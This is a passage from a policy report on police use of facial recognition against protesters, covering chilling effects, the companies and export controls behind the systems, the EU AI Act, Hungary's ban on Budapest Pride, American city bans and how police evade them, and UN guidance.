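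Even a large deterrent effect could go unnoticed. If a fifth of a crowd of 50,000 stayed away, 40,000 people would still come. Organisers' and police estimates of a march's size can differ by far more than that drop, as they did in Hong Kong in 2019.

### Activists who believe they are watched

Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. All were opposition politicians, journalists or activists who had experienced state surveillance or strongly suspected it. They described censoring themselves, losing friends who feared guilt by association, and distrusting colleagues. One Ugandan, whom broadcasters had persuaded to tone down television appearances, said, "now I have to talk in parables".

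These accounts describe real changes in behaviour, but they provide little evidence about facial recognition. The surveillance was a mixture of phone monitoring, physical tailing and informers, and informers seem to have done the most damage to trust. Many interviewees also feared arrest, torture or disappearance. The researchers chose people who believed the state was watching them, so the interviews cannot show how common such changes are. All the interviewees were still politically active, so the sample probably leaves out people whom surveillance had silenced completely.

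The effect also occurs under less harsh governments and with older technology. Murray and colleagues cite research on protests against fracking in Britain, where police openly filmed people. One interviewee said some local people who felt strongly about the issue were too scared to get involved. Landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew their support after police contacted them.

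### Could identification make protest safer?

Reliable identification might also protect peaceful protesters. If police can wait a week and still find the person who threw a bottle, they have less reason to charge at, tear-gas or detain everyone standing nearby.

The investigation of the Capitol attack is probably the best example, since prosecutors later charged rioters but not the many others who had only attended that morning's rally. The scanning at King's Cross in May 2026 also fits the argument, since police let nearly everyone walk on.

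In Moscow, police used the same method against peaceful people after the April 2021 rally for Navalny. A large crowd normally protects its members because police can arrest only a limited number of people in an evening. Footage weakens that protection by letting police make the arrests later.

Broader evidence from China supports the same conclusion. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance helps rulers identify committed opponents, so they can repress them and spend less on keeping the rest of the public content. In counties that installed such systems, arrests of activists rose and spending on public services fell.

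Identifying individuals does not reliably replace indiscriminate force either. In July 2026, Delhi police used facial recognition at Jantar Mantar in the same week that they used tear gas and pellet guns on the marchers. Nobody seems to have compared how often police use force or mass arrest at similar protests with and without facial recognition. Whether the technology spares peaceful people depends mostly on whom police treat as an offender, and it does not protect them where attending the protest is itself an offence.

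### How protest changes

Protesters often adapt instead of giving up. Hong Kong's demonstrators wore masks and shone lasers at cameras in 2019, and students on university campuses have worn masks and keffiyehs, the chequered scarves associated with the Palestinian cause, to hide from cameras, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests*. An activist in Zimbabwe told Murray and colleagues that organisers had replaced big demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends.

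These tactics have drawbacks. A group that admits only people it already trusts cannot easily grow. Masked crowds can look more threatening to onlookers, and they gave Hong Kong's government a reason to ban masks. Having no leaders makes it harder for police to know whom to arrest, but it also means the government has nobody to negotiate with.

Moving protest online may not avoid the deterrent effect either. In Xu's experiment, digital monitoring made students less willing to complain online but did not measurably affect what they would say to other students in person. Someone who fears digital monitoring may therefore be safer talking to a neighbour than posting.

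There is good evidence that protesters change tactics, but facial recognition is rarely the only reason. Protesters also wear masks for other reasons, and Hong Kong's 2019 movement avoided having leaders partly because courts had jailed leaders of the 2014 protests. Journalists are less likely to report a gathering of ten friends than a march, so some of the fall in recorded protests could be a shift to gatherings too small to make the news.

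### Crowds that came anyway

Announced surveillance does not always keep people away. Budapest Pride drew a record crowd in June 2025 despite a ban and the threat of facial recognition. In Iran, protests continued to spread after some people received texts warning that the authorities had noted their presence. Cameras can also cause a protest, as they did at al-Aqsa in 2017. A government threat may advertise the event or anger people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Police are also less likely to punish any one person in a very large crowd.

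These cases show that the technology does not reliably prevent protest. It may still have deterred some people, since nobody knows how many would have come without it. Reporters also tend to notice a defiant crowd more than a protest that never took place.

The declines are just as hard to interpret. Mass protest in Hong Kong stopped before the new cameras arrived, Russian courts were imposing longer sentences, and Iran's January protests shrank after mass killings and an internet shutdown. Such repression could explain a decline even without the cameras.

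The expected punishment for protesting is roughly the chance of being identified multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 1% chance of five years in prison and a 10% chance of six months both come to about 18 days. Cameras raise the chance of identification and harsh laws lengthen the sentence, so if a country introduces both at once, researchers cannot tell which one kept people at home.

### A better test

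The chilling effect on marches is the least well measured, and measuring it by comparing real marches would be slow. If attendance at otherwise similar marches typically varies by 30%, reliably detecting a 20% drop would take about 70 marches, half with announced scanning and half without. London's pro-Palestinian coalition, one of the most active in Europe, held 33 large marches in two and a half years.

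A quicker study could recruit the organisers of a march where police have already announced scanning. The organisers would send supporters their usual invitation, and a random half would also get a plain notice of the announcement. An anonymous survey would later ask supporters whether they went. Cantoni and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can study a real march in this way. The difference in turnout between the two groups would measure how much knowing about the cameras keeps people away, at least among supporters who had not already heard about them.

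Police would have to publish a log of every face search connected with a protest, including the suspected offence and whether the search led to a charge, for the public to find out whether identification spares peaceful protesters. The log would show whether the searches were mostly for people suspected of offences such as assault, as the police argument implies, or for people who had only attended.

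## Who sells the systems, and who buys them

Police and armies buy most of these systems from private companies, many of them foreign. Governments can restrict the sales, but they wrote most of their rules for weapons, phone interception and spyware, and those rules fit facial recognition badly.

### The sellers

Chinese companies offer the most complete packages. Hikvision and Dahua are the world's two largest makers of surveillance cameras, and Tiandy is a smaller rival. Huawei sells "safe city" systems that combine cameras, networks, storage and a police control room. It supplied Uganda's national camera network. Ugandan police said the network had helped them trace some of the more than 800 people they arrested after protests in November 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had also helped Ugandan and Zambian officials spy on political opponents, which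 Huawei denied.

Companies elsewhere tend to sell one part of the system. Several of them have already appeared in the cases above.

| Seller | Home country | Product | Buyer | Reported use on protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | camera network | Ugandan police | yes, 2020 |
| NtechLab | Russia | face matching | Moscow, Iranian companies | yes in Moscow, unproven in Iran |
| Smart Shooter | Israel | remote-controlled launcher | Israeli army | yes, at al-Aroub |
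| Herta Security | Spain | face matching | Indian railways and prisons | none documented |
| Clearview AI | United States | face search | American police and ICE | yes, 2020 |
| NEC | Japan | face matching | London's Metropolitan Police | yes, 2026 |
| Innefu Labs | India | face matching | Delhi police | yes, for the 2020 riots |

A foreign maker often has no direct contract with the police. A local company, called an integrator, wins the tender, buys software licences and installs the equipment. This is practical because the integrator knows the procurement rules and can send a technician, but it also lets the maker say that it does not know or control what the police do. In Iran, a shell company bought NtechLab's FindFace, apparently to conceal the sale. Chinese cameras also reached Iran through intermediaries and resellers, according to the Lowy Institute.

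### Who buys from China and who from America

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 international AI deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies were the sellers in 250 of them and American companies in 215. Software searched company websites and news reports for announced deals, and people checked the results.

The averages below are for the 100 largest economies.

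| Deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Chinese sellers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| American sellers | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance technology overall, partly because they are richer. Chinese companies supplied about a quarter of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies, but less than a tenth in mature democracies.

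Some countries trade more with China in everything, so the economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced goods. Relative to those goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance technology to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, and plausible values range from 2 to 43 points. For American sellers, the difference was close to zero.

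In a year when unrest was unusually high (by one standard deviation), an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy systems from China, depending on the calculation. There was no similar rise in the years just before or after, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. The 7-point estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

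The "unrest" data comes from a news database that counts public disapproval and investigations as well as protests and violence. The deals vary too, and include an Israeli sale of tools that Brazil's federal police used against drug smugglers. A sale of four cameras would count as much as the sale of a national network. Prices were available for only about 5% of deals. Companies may also keep quiet about embarrassing customers, though the results changed little when the economists left out American sellers, which they thought most likely to do this.

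The study therefore gives good evidence about who buys and some evidence about when, but it does not show what the buyers did with the equipment. Of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are small. Governments in this group also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, and their elections became less fair, so the software may be one sign of a crackdown rather than its cause.

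The economists stopped counting in 2021, and no one seems to have done a similar count since. Newer evidence comes mainly from investigations of individual companies.

### Herta Security in India

*Made in Spain* (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, 2026), an investigation led by the newsroom Investigate Europe, traces how face-matching software from Herta Security, a Barcelona company founded in 2009, came to run in Indian railway stations. Herta supplied four or five cameras for a project in Mumbai around 2014. A larger project followed in 2022, when a Delhi company won an €11.5 million contract for video surveillance at hundreds of stations in eastern India. That system uses Herta's face-matching software.

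Eastern Railway, the state operator, announced in 2025 that 540 facial recognition systems were working at 143 of a planned 392 stations. A match alerts an armed police force that can stop the person. One of Herta's Indian partners said about a million people were on the watchlist. The authorities have not published the criteria for adding someone, and people have no way to contest a match.

A list that long would cause serious accuracy problems. When checking against a million faces, software with Corsight's error rate at threshold 55 would make about one false match per hundred passers-by. A much higher threshold would avoid this, but nobody has published the railway's threshold or error rate.

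According to Herta's partners and marketing material, its other Indian customers include three Delhi prison complexes, a temple in Ayodhya and the city of Ahmedabad, where the company claims 140 facial recognition cameras. A source at one partner estimated that more than 4,000 cameras in India use the software. Herta confirmed that it has customers in the country but would not name them.

Part of the programme is linked to the Nirbhaya Fund, which the government created after the gang rape and murder of a student on a Delhi bus in 2012. Roughly half of the money has gone to surveillance and policing, and 31% to victim support and helplines. Flavia Agnes, a lawyer who estimates that she has worked on 100,000 cases of violence against women, said she had never seen such surveillance help identify an attacker. She estimated that the victim knows the rapist in about 95% of cases, and cameras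 in stations can do little about those.

There is no documented use of Herta's software at an Indian protest. But its founder, Javier Rodríguez Saeta, has named demonstrations among the events it suits, and police can use station cameras to find people on their way to a march, as they did in Moscow. The EU has given Herta more than €3 million for research since 2020. The largest grant supported a project to detect "abnormal activities" in large gatherings. Herta says EU money does not pay for its commercial deployments, although research may add to its general expertise.

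### Why the EU allows the sale

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has largely banned police from using live facial recognition in public places. The exceptions cover searches for missing people and certain victims, imminent terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes, and a judge must approve each use. Four legal scholars told Schmidt and colleagues that the eastern railway system and the one in Ahmedabad would be unlawful in the EU. One of them, Catherine Jasserand of KU Leuven, said both were too broad to fit the exceptions.

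The prohibition applies to using the software in this way within the EU, but does not stop a company from writing it or selling it elsewhere. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, calls this a "dangerous double standard" and wants to stop exports of systems that the EU would not permit at home.

A complete export ban would be stricter than the EU's own rules, which allow European police to use the same software under certain exceptions. Allowing sales only to buyers who accept similar limits, such as a short watchlist and approval by a judge, would match those rules more closely. Herta says it cannot control how public authorities or integrators use its products. That is true of daily operations, but a company that licenses and updates software can write conditions into the contract and stop the updates if a customer breaks them.

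### Export licences

The EU could stop some of these sales under its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military or repressive uses. Exporters need a licence for any item on its list, which includes spyware and phone interception equipment but not facial recognition. Article 5 extends the requirement to unlisted surveillance products that may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

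Article 5 is hard to apply to facial recognition. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, explained in 2024 that the product must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Under the European Commission's guidelines, surveillance is covert when people cannot reasonably expect it. The guidelines say that face-matching software "could" qualify, but passengers can see the cameras in a railway station, so surveillance there may not count as covert. Unless the authorities step in, exporters also have to ask for a licence only if they are aware of the intended misuse.

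Herta would probably avoid the licence requirement on both points. Its cameras in India are visible, and their official purpose is to find wanted and missing people. A regulator might still argue that matching a face against a secret list is covert even when the camera is visible. Rodríguez once said he had foreseen a need to "identify people who did not want to be identified". No public record shows whether Herta applied for a licence or whether the Spanish authorities thought it needed one.

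Official figures suggest that few exporters of facial recognition apply for permission to export it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export surveillance products in 2024. Phone interception systems, communication monitoring software and spyware account for 297 of them, which leaves at most about 23 for all other surveillance products. Authorities approved 293 applications that year and refused 13.

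The published figures do not show which product went to which country. The Commission's guidelines tell governments to report products and destinations separately, and the Commission says that combining them could reveal exporters' identities. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that this defeats the purpose of the reporting rule. The group requested the information from all 27 member states and obtained only part of it, including sales of interception equipment from Poland to Rwanda. Human Rights Watch also criticises the regulation for not requiring exporters to look for risks. A company that asks few questions is less likely to become "aware" of them, although Germany's export authority warns that deliberately looking away can count as awareness.

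In 2024 the US government proposed requiring licences for exports of facial recognition. Because the rule names the technology, it would apply whether or not a visible camera counts as covert. The government had not adopted the rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

### Blacklists and sanctions

Anyone who wants to send American parts, software or technology to a foreign company on the US Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. The department added Hikvision and Dahua to the list in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in China's Xinjiang region. Hikvision's revenue still grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. The listing may have raised the company's costs and slowed improvements to its products, but it did not stop Hikvision from selling cameras.

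In December 2021 IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry, reported that the Chinese video surveillance company Tiandy was selling to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and police. A year later the US Commerce Department added Tiandy to its Entity List, partly because of its dealings with Iran, and Intel stopped supplying it with chips. Losing a chip supplier hurts a company that makes video recorders, but the listing does not prohibit Tiandy from selling Iran cameras made from Chinese parts.

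In July 2023 the Council of the European Union sanctioned NtechLab, its competitor Tevian, Moscow's police, the city's IT department and a city-owned company that ran the software tenders (*Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495*, 2023). The Council said it did so because police had used the system to detain peaceful protesters, journalists and men avoiding the draft. Sanctions of this type freeze a company's assets and forbid EU citizens and companies to give it funds, according to *Council of the EU sanctions 9 individuals* (2023), law firm Willkie's summary of an earlier listing.

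These measures matter most to a company that needs European customers or investors. Moscow and Tehran can keep paying NtechLab without involving Europe, and the leaked Iranian contracts whose dates are known were signed before the EU listed the company. The regulation also left out VisionLabs, whose technology runs Sfera, the metro system that flagged people for preventive detention. The EU had already listed Synesis, a Belarusian company, in December 2020 over surveillance in Belarus, yet Moscow had contracts for its software in 2022.

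The sanctions publicly link a company to specific abuses, which may deter investors and employees. Nobody seems to have measured whether NtechLab lost business.

### Tear gas and launchers

Governments have controlled exports of riot equipment for longer than exports of software. The EU requires licences to export tear gas, pepper spray and electric shock weapons under its arms export rules and a separate regulation on goods that could be used for torture.

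British and American export restrictions on Hong Kong probably came too late to do much to protect people on the streets in 2019. Britain stopped issuing new licences for crowd control equipment to the territory in June, and the United States banned sales of tear gas and rubber bullets to its police in November. Hong Kong police fired about 150 rounds of tear gas on 12 June and some 16,000 by early December. They had stocks, and that autumn they were also firing gas made in mainland China. The restrictions did end British and American involvement in future supply.

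Smart Shooter's exports need a licence from Israel's defence ministry. The ministry also directed and funded the development of the company's remote-controlled system, according to Who Profits, an Israeli group that researches companies involved in the occupation. The group reports a launcher above Aida refugee camp in Bethlehem, in addition to the ones in Hebron and al-Aroub.

Smart Shooter's known foreign sales are of rifle sights, mostly for shooting down small drones. A soldier locks on to a target, and the rifle fires only when the sight is lined up to hit it, according to Janes. EDR Magazine's *Smart Shooter receives follow-on U.S. Army award for SMASH 2000LE* (2026) values a May 2026 US Army order at about $10.7 million. The US Navy followed with a $1.8 million contract, after the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had signed agreements, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Smart Shooter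 secures US Navy contract for SMASH 2000LE fire control systems*. The Israeli business site CTech reports that at least $34 million of orders were due for delivery in the second half of 2026. The British Army bought 225 sights through a British dealer in 2023.

There is no public record of a foreign police force buying the crowd-control launcher. But the launcher and the sights use similar software to lock on to a target, so military orders pay for technology that the company could also sell for use on crowds.

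### Companies and investors that withdraw

Microsoft's venture fund invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, in 2019. That October NBC News reported that AnyVision's software was part of a secret surveillance project in the West Bank. Microsoft hired lawyers led by a former US attorney general, Eric Holder, to investigate. They found in March 2020 that the software was in use at crossings between Israel and the West Bank but had not powered the mass surveillance programme described in the press. Microsoft sold its stake anyway and said it would stop making minority investments in facial recognition companies, because such stakes give an investor too little control over how customers use the product.

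After Microsoft withdrew its investment, AnyVision raised $235 million from other investors in 2021, more than three times as much as in the 2019 round that Microsoft had joined.

Of the 23 American companies in the trade study, three had published limits on their own sales: IBM refused to sell to certain types of government, Microsoft to police departments and Google to all governments. Beraja and colleagues checked whether these policies had pushed autocracies towards China. Autocracies already leaned towards Chinese suppliers, though less strongly, before Microsoft announced the first policy in 2018, so most of China's lead in these markets must have another explanation. Chinese companies that win police contracts at home gain access to large amounts of video for training their software, and the economists found that these companies become more likely to export.

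### Would buyers simply go elsewhere?

Sellers and some governments argue that refusing a sale achieves nothing because the buyer will find another supplier. The cases give this argument considerable support. Hong Kong replaced British tear gas, and the trade study found sellers in 36 countries. Elections also became less fair in weak democracies and autocracies that bought American surveillance technology during unrest, although that estimate is less certain than the one for Chinese purchases.

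But the substitutes are not always as good. Iranian agencies chose Russian software over local products that reportedly handled live video badly. If NtechLab had refused to sell to them, Iran might have found a Chinese supplier, or it might have spent several more years with software that worked poorly. Such a delay would have some benefit for people who protest in the meantime. The argument also does not settle whether a company should take part in an abuse that others would commit without it.

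Export controls would work better if the main exporting countries agreed on them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 governments coordinate their controls, is not binding. China is not a member, and Russia's membership makes it hard to add new surveillance products to the arrangement's control list.

Even an agreed rule would have gaps. An integrator that has the software can install it for a customer the maker never approved. Police who use an online service such as Clearview's receive only search results, which fit poorly into rules about goods and software crossing a border. Components are even harder to control, because Herta's software runs on the same kind of graphics chips as most other AI. The EU guidelines recommend that some component makers check how customers will use their products, but only for parts designed mainly for covert surveillance.

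The European Commission (2026) began a full evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation in June and announced a public consultation for July. Naming live facial recognition in the regulation would settle whether a sale like Herta's needs a licence. National authorities would still decide whether to grant the licence, since the Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that member states are "solely responsible" for those decisions.

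## Bans, laws and court rulings, and what they changed

Export rules try to control who gets facial recognition, while most other safeguards try to control how police use it. These safeguards help protesters if they stop police from using the software at a march, get someone's data deleted or put a wrong right. Police have found ways around most of these safeguards, and the rules allow some of those workarounds.

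### What the EU AI Act forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent imminent threats to life or real threats of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Act does not bind Herta's customers in India.

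An exception applies only in countries that have passed a law allowing it, and governments may choose stricter rules, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. Police must assess the effect on people's rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, they can start scanning and request approval within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

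Under these rules, police could ask to scan a march for a named murder suspect, but they could not scan it to find out who came or to look for people with a record of minor disorder. A general watchlist like the one London's police used at King's Cross would be very hard to justify.

The Act is much more lenient about searches of recorded footage, a distinction that Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) examines. It classes retrospective facial recognition as "high-risk", so police may use it under conditions. Article 26 requires approval within 48 hours when police search for a particular suspect or convict. They need no approval for the initial identification of an unknown suspect, the usual reason for searching protest footage, if the search rests on facts directly linked to the offence. The article forbids untargeted searches that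 have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

These conditions were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The original timetable already gave public bodies until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. So at the end of 2026 the ban on live scanning applies, but the Act may not yet protect people from searches of footage recorded at a past march.

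Enforcement is another weakness of the EU's AI Act. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million, but each country decides whether its supervisors can fine public authorities. People can complain to a supervisor, though the Act gives them no right to compensation. The Act also exempts systems that a state uses only for national security.

The AI Act's ban has stopped at least one system. Czech police switched off live facial recognition at Prague's airport in August 2025, and EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, credited the Act. The cameras had kept running for about six months after the ban took effect. The first serious test involving a march came from Hungary.

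### Hungary and Budapest Pride

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, passed three amendments within 24 hours. They banned assemblies showing content that the child protection law kept from minors, including anything that "promotes" homosexuality. Hungary became the first EU country to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). Participants risked fines of about €500, and organisers up to a year in prison. People could appeal against a fine, but the tax office would collect it immediately, according to Bluewin's *Record Pride in Budapest could be followed by record penalties* (2025).

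The amendments also let police use facial recognition for any infraction, even jaywalking, as four civil liberties groups point out in Liberties' *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. Previously, police could use it only for infractions punishable by detention.

If Hungarian police had scanned the march live to fine people for attending, they would clearly have broken Article 5, since a petty offence falls far below the four-year threshold. The dispute was about whether the Hungarian system counts as live. It compares still images, such as frames from street cameras, with a government database. The four groups argued that police now have a direct connection to that database and could identify people while a protest was still under way. The AI Act counts short delays as real time so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

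That argument works against police who use the system that way. But Hungarian police could just as easily have collected footage on the day and posted the fines a week later. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a delay counts as significant once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed, if not sooner. Fining marchers by post would therefore probably have been retrospective use, which the ban does not cover. It might have broken the weaker rule against untargeted searches without a link to a crime, but that rule did not yet apply.

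The groups asked the European Commission to open infringement proceedings, which can end in a case before the EU's Court of Justice, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. There is no sign that the Commission opened proceedings over facial recognition.

Police banned the Budapest march, and the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, took over as its main organiser. On 28 June 2025 it drew the largest crowd in its history. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* gives an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 people, while the organisers put the figure at 350,000 to 400,000 (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). The 2024 march, which was not banned, drew 35,000.

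Police did not intervene on the day of the Budapest march. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) told people planning to attend the next banned march, in Pécs, that by September the authorities had not fined the Budapest participants or taken any other action against them. No published account shows that police ran footage of the Budapest march through the software.

The size of the crowd probably explains part of the decision. If an officer needed ten minutes to check each match and issue a fine, dealing with 300,000 people would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one officer's work. But crowd size cannot be the only reason, because Moscow's police showed after the Navalny rally that a few hundred cases are enough to frighten others. The government would also have been fining voters less than a year before an election. Neither reason involves the AI Act, and nobody has produced evidence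 that the Act influenced the decision.

The threat may even have increased attendance. Zita Hrubi, the spokesperson for Budapest Pride, told Vatai (2026), in *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”*, that much of the 2025 crowd came more out of opposition to the government than out of support for the community.

The authorities were harder on the organisers. Prosecutors charged a mayor and a civic activist over the Budapest and Pécs events, then dropped the charges on 4 June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). Orbán had lost the election to Péter Magyar in April, the same month the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection clause behind the Pride ban breached EU law.

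In June 2026, police allowed the Budapest Pride march under the same assembly law they had used to ban it a year earlier. Lavers (2026) reported in *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march* that tens of thousands of people took part. A lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union warned that the law could still be used to harass marchers.

HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026) reports that six groups asked the new government to repeal the assembly ban, restore the old limits on facial recognition, and hold a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that parliament removed the anti-LGBTQ wording from the child protection law in October. This should leave the assembly ban with little to prohibit,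 because the ban takes its definition from that clause. But Meduza mentions no change to the facial recognition rules, which apply to all infractions and all protests.

### American bans and the agency next door

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. By the end of 2021, about two dozen cities, counties and states had passed bans or tight limits. Nobody seems to keep a reliable count of how many remain. Most of the city bans appear to be still in force, while some of the broader state rules have ended.

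| Place | Rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | ban on use by city departments, 2019 | apparently in force; police asked outside agencies to search |
| Austin, Texas | ban on police use, 2020 | a neighbouring force ran searches for Austin police |
| California | three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, from 2020 | expired at the start of 2023 |
| New Orleans | ban on police use, 2020 | the council allowed searches for violent crime suspects in 2022 |
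| Minneapolis | ban on use by city departments, 2021 | apparently in force; does not bind federal agents |
| Virginia | local police needed the legislature's permission, 2021 | a 2022 law gave permission, with conditions |

In May 2024, The Washington Post documented the most common way around a ban, which is to have another police agency run the search. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches at least five times since 2019. The department said that none had produced a match and that the requests had broken the city's rules, but the city imposed no penalty. Austin's police had received the results of at least 13 searches from the police of Leander, a nearby town. San Francisco's ordinance covers information that comes from facial recognition as well as the software itself, so better drafting would not have prevented the requests there. The city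 lacked someone with the power to check compliance and consequences for officers who ignored the rule.

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a non-profit organisation, had been scanning faces on New Orleans streets since early 2023 with a private network of more than 200 cameras and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The city's 2022 rules allowed police to search for a particular suspect in a violent crime, but not to scan everyone who walked past. Police also left most of the resulting arrests out of the reports they had to give the city council. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper started asking questions.

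The best documented evasion of limits on face searches in a protest case comes from New York, where a police policy, rather than a ban, restricts the searches mainly to arrest and parole photographs. After a protest at Columbia University in April 2024, a detective was trying to identify a student accused of throwing an object at a counter-protester and asked a fire marshal, an investigator in the city's fire department, for help. The marshal ran a picture of the student through Clearview AI, found photographs of the student online, including some from a school formal, and helped obtain the student's driving licence record.

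A criminal court judge dismissed the case in June 2025 and criticised how the agencies had gathered the information. THE CITY, a local news site, reported the episode the following month. The student got some redress, but only because the case reached a court and the defence lawyers obtained the emails between the two departments. If an officer had used such a search only to put a name in a file, there would have been no case for a judge to review.

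City bans also apply only to the city's own staff. Minneapolis passed its ban in February 2021, less than a year after George Floyd's murder there. Five years later, federal immigration agents were telling people in the city that they were using facial recognition on them, and the council had no power to stop it.

Despite these gaps, the bans limit the scale of use. Five requests in five years is probably far fewer searches than a police force with its own licence would make. Detectives who have to ask another agency for a search probably do so only for cases that seem important. That doesn't much help protesters if police consider the protest important, as they did in New York.

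### The company pauses of 2020

During the George Floyd protests, three technology companies announced within four days that they would limit sales of facial recognition. IBM said on 8 June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon then barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until the country had a national law based on human rights.

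The companies' promises are still partly in place. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, but the pause covers only police use of Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. In 2024 the FBI disclosed that it was starting a project to use the software to find items such as weapons in images and video. Congress has not passed a national law on facial recognition, and in 2024 Microsoft banned American police from using its AI services for that purpose. IBM has interpreted its promise the most loosely. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million for a British Home Office biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said the work was not mass surveillance and was consistent with its commitment.

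The pauses led at least one police agency, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, to suspend its use of Rekognition. The office was the software's best-known police customer. But the companies that supplied most of the searches in this period, such as Clearview, NEC and Idemia, made no such promise. Miami's police used Clearview on a protest in the same weeks that the three companies announced their pauses. The pauses also gave nobody a right to have a picture deleted, and the companies could end them at any time.

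### What the United Nations asks for

United Nations bodies have called for stricter limits than most governments have imposed, but only in non-binding documents. In 2020 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful protests until states could show that it met standards on privacy, accuracy and discrimination. In 2021 she called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, with similar conditions. No state appears to have adopted either moratorium in response.

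In March 2024 Clément Voule, the UN's independent expert on freedom of assembly, presented a model protocol for policing protests to the Human Rights Council. He wrote it with the UN human rights office and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, after consulting police officers and activists. Under the protocol, the main duty of the police is to help protests take place, and they are advised not to use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants. It adds practical detail to General Comment 37, including on planning, communication with organisers and reviewing an operation afterwards. Police forces can adopt it without a new law, but there is no public evidence yet that any force has changed a deployment because of it.

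The UN's 2020 human rights guidance on less-lethal weapons says officers should fire rubber, plastic or foam rounds only at a violent individual who threatens to injure someone, and should aim at the lower abdomen or legs. It warns that firing from an elevated position makes a hit to the head more likely. That warning applies to the launchers at al-Aroub in the West Bank, which stand on a guard tower, though software that keeps a steady aim at the legs might offset the danger.

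Efforts to limit trade in such weapons are slow. The EU, Argentina and Mongolia founded the Alliance for Torture-Free Trade in 2017, and about 60 states have joined. In 2022 a group of UN-appointed experts proposed common standards. The following year Alice Edwards, the UN's special rapporteur on torture, listed some 20 kinds of equipment that she considers inherently cruel and wants states to ban. She wants trade controls, rather than a ban, for ordinary tear gas and many kinds of round. She also called for a treaty, which states have not agreed on. The EU's regulation shows that a treaty is feasible, but the regulation covers only equipment, not the software that aims it.

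### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The table ranks five safeguards by how much evidence shows they have prevented facial recognition from being used on someone. The evidence is thin for all five.

| Safeguard | Best evidence that it stopped a use | Deletion or redress | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Prague airport, 2025; few searches in San Francisco | a court case, if the search comes to light | another agency, a private network, or a search of recordings |
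| Approval in advance | Jerusalem Pride, 2022 | deletion after a refusal, under the AI Act | emergency clauses; exemptions for first identification |
| Published watchlist rules | London march, September 2025 | damages for individuals who sue | police write the rules and can change them |
| Independent audit | none at a protest | none | lawmakers can ignore the findings |
| Deletion duties | none | regulators' orders against Clearview | keeping images anyway, or staying out of reach |

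Police object that a ban on facial recognition also removes it where it is clearly useful, such as in finding the people who beat officers at the Capitol. This is a strong objection to banning every retrospective search, but a much weaker one to banning live scanning at demonstrations, since police can look for the same wanted people on any other day. A ban on live scanning at demonstrations would also be easier to enforce, because people can see cameras and vans but not database searches. The Indian Supreme Court could order something close to this narrower ban if it accepts the petition on peaceful assemblies.

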